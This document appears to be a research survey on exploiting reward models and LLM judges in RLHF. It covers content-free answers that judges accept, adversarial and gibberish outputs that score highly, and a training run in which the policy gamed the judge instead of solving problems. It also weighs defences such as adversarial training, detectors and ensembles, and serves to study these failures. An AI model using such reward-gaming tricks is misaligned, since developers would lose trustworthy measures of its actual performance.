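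Reward models are worse at rejecting a plausible answer to a slightly different question. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on pairs in which one response answered the prompt and the other answered a related one. The models scored the right response higher in 47% to 92% of pairs, and four of the eight did so in less than 54%, about the same as guessing. *Poolwise* keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt, so good writing can't affect the result. In *HARVE* the two responses differ, so an off-topic response can score higher if the reward model favors its style.

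Reward models for math rely little on the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used one to pick the best of 16 solutions on four benchmarks. Average accuracy was 66.5% when the reward model had the question and 66.1% when it didn't, compared with 64.4% without best-of-n. Swapping in another problem's question or changing the numbers in the original affected the scores more than removing the question did, so the model does respond to contradictions. Solutions often restate the problem, which may be why removing the question matters so little.

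Some language model judges accept the same content-free answer to many different questions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short, generic openings, which the judge marked as correct. They then tested ten content-free answers on five reasoning benchmarks. Although the judges had the question and a correct reference answer, Llama 3 70B accepted the content-free answers 80.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time. The rates were 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

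Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models were the best compromise between accuracy and robustness. The 72B model accepted far more of the empty answers than the 7B model, which accepted 12.6%. Having the models write out their reasoning and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the 72B model's acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

Removing the question from the judge's input helped more reliably. On grade-school math, the 72B model's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because the judge had been solving the problem and comparing its own solution with the reference. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge also often needs to see such questions to interpret the answers.

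Standard reward models can fail just as badly when an attacker searches for their weaknesses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies to produce outputs that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They targeted three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse of two outputs in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. The smallest model gave high scores to outputs that only repeated the prompt, much as the search models overrated passages containing the query. The 70B model rewarded nonsense in the middle of long answers, and the 340B model rewarded text without punctuation.

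In a more extreme test, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text with high scores. Its main target was an 8B reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. In two versions of the attack, 97.6% and 100% of the gibberish outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens never did, so the reward model doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar. The attacking policy produced outputs for each prompt, so the test doesn't prove that any single text would score highly on every prompt. But the attack also worked on prompts from a dataset it wasn't trained on, so it seems to depend little on the prompt.

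This can happen because the score, r(x, y) = w · h(x, y), is high whenever the hidden state h lies far along w, whatever the reason. In a bi-encoder, the prompt can't change the output's vector, so a generic output keeps any advantage it gets from f̄. A joint model can learn to cancel that advantage when the output doesn't fit the prompt, but the architecture doesn't force it to. There seems to be no published test of whether a joint reward model is more robust than a bi-encoder trained on the same data.

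### How a policy differs from a spammer

A spammer usually learns only where a page ranks, and may have to wait for the search engine to process each change. A policy gets far more feedback during training. The gibberish experiment used 64 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt, so 1,000 steps would produce 512,000 outputs, each with an exact score. This much feedback can uncover a weakness in the scorer even if the policy has no intention to cheat.

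However, the policy can only exploit outputs it samples. A kind of output with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.05% chance of appearing at least once in 512,000 samples. The policy is more likely to reach such an output gradually, if each small step toward it also raises the score.

The KL penalty imposes a second limit. Rearranging the equation that Jin and colleagues use for the best possible policy gives the relative probability of an exploit a and an ordinary output y:

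π(a | x) / π(y | x) = (π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(y | x)) · e^((r(x, a) − r(x, y)) / β)

Suppose exploits make up one in a million outputs of the reference policy, β is 0.1, and all other outputs have the same reward. If the exploits score one point higher, the penalty keeps them to about 2% of outputs, but if they score two points higher, they make up 99.8%. The penalty therefore works well against moderate scoring errors but may fail against larger ones.

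The penalty works better against long gibberish, because every unlikely token adds to it. If each of 2,000 tokens is 100 times less likely than in ordinary text, the extra penalty is β × 2,000 × log 100. With β = 0.1, that is about 921 points, far more than the 16 to 26 points by which the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers on average. With β = 0.001, it is only about 9 points, so the gibberish would still score higher. Zhang and colleagues turned the penalty off, so their success rates measure the reward model's weaknesses and don't predict what would happen in an ordinary training run.

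Ordinary training also seems to find fewer weaknesses than a deliberate attack. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies normally, but for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Human annotators confirmed that the reward models had preferred a worse output in 18% to 24% of cases, compared with 79% to 100% for the deliberate attacks. But the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed happened without an attacker. The outputs became very short and the KL divergence rose sharply, so developers watching either measure could have stopped the run.

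### Detectors and fluency filters

Search engines can try to remove manipulated passages before ranking them. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to detect added text. The one trained on random sentences missed at most 1% of the passages containing such sentences on six of seven datasets, but it missed 8.9% on the seventh, a set of COVID-19 articles. The other, trained on potentially hateful sentences, missed 12% to 26% of the passages containing random ones. It also wrongly flagged 12.6% of normal passages from a financial dataset. Using such a detector as part of a reward would be risky, because training would favor any manipulation it missed.

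Developers can also use a detector to monitor training without making it part of the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model whose internal representation is meant to keep only information relevant to human preferences. In that representation, outputs that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward lay much farther from the original policy's outputs than normal outputs did. Developers could use this distance to notice when a run is going wrong. If they subtracted the distance from the reward, though, the policy might learn to exploit the reward model while keeping the distance small.

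Some problems can be found before training starts. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2026) measures how confidently a reward model prefers the better of two outputs, then repeats the measurement after changes such as typos or different formatting. A paired statistical test shows whether confidence has fallen by more than chance would explain. This tests robustness to ordinary variation, a lower standard than robustness to a policy searching for the reward model's errors.

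Fluency filters flag improbable text, so they can catch some gradient-optimized passages, which often read unnaturally. Tamber and Lin point out that attackers get around these filters by choosing words more carefully. The closest equivalent in RLHF is the KL penalty, which also lowers the reward for improbable text. Neither reliably stops the empty answers that judges accept or outputs that repeat the prompt, since these can be fluent.

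A simpler defense for judges is to change their instructions. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o not to give the top score to passages with unrelated content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages with added random sentences that got the top score fell from 42.5% to 9.8%, but 89.5% still scored at least 2. The judge's average error against human relevance labels also rose from 0.56 to 0.64 points.

### Adversarial training and ensembles

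Training on examples of the attack has worked better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty answers, labeled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The resulting 7B judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty answers in the test, none of which were in its training data, and its agreement with human verdicts barely changed. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, however. The same base model accepted 12.6% before any training as a judge and 1.1% after training without the extra examples. Adding those examples also lowered the highest acceptance rate for any one empty answer on any one benchmark from 11.5% to 2.9%.

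Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data for standard reward models, each pairing an adversarial output with an ordinary one that should beat it. They retrained the reward model, attacked it again and added the new failures. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Language model judges rated policies trained with the improved reward model above the starting policy for two to three times as many training steps as policies trained with a standard one.

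The improvement took about three times as much computation, 672 GPU hours instead of 224. In a test with a gold reward model instead of people, adversarial training made policies more stable but only slightly improved their best performance. The reward model's RewardBench accuracy rose by less than one point, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark would hardly have shown the difference in robustness. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

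A method called RRM uses responses to other prompts as extra training examples, which is close to using random negatives in search. It teaches the reward model that a good response to one prompt can be a bad response to another. Bukharin and colleagues found it a strong alternative to adversarial examples, though training was less stable. The two methods could be combined.

They also tested ensembles, which score each output with several reward models and use either the average or the average minus the standard deviation, which penalizes outputs the models disagree on. Adversarial training did at least as well as both in the test with a gold reward model and was more stable with real preference data. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary outputs (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for adversarial ones (−0.70), so it is more useful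 for finding extreme failures than for adjusting every reward.

An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. Attacks on the three large reward models transferred weakly or not at all, which is encouraging. In search, however, many of the passages with added query words that fooled BGE-large, a bi-encoder, also fooled MonoT5-large, a cross-encoder. Combining the two designs therefore doesn't guarantee that one will catch the other's mistakes.

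HARVE, the method from the study of off-topic answers, changes a reward model without retraining it. For pairs in which the model prefers the worse output, it averages the change in the hidden state from the better output to the worse one. After scaling this average to length 1, it has a direction v that is associated with the mistake. For a single direction, the edit is

w_new = w − α(w · v)v

With α = 1, moving the hidden state along v no longer changes the score. Liu and colleagues removed directions for three or four kinds of mistake per model, often with α above 1. Accuracy on those kinds of mistake rose by an average of 21.1 points, 13.7 more than with the better of two fine-tuning methods. Accuracy on off-topic answers, which weren't among the examples used to find the directions, rose by 1 to 18 points for six of the eight models and fell by 1 to 3 points for the other two. These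 results come from fixed pairs of outputs, and a policy trained against the edited model could still exploit directions that the examples didn't reveal.
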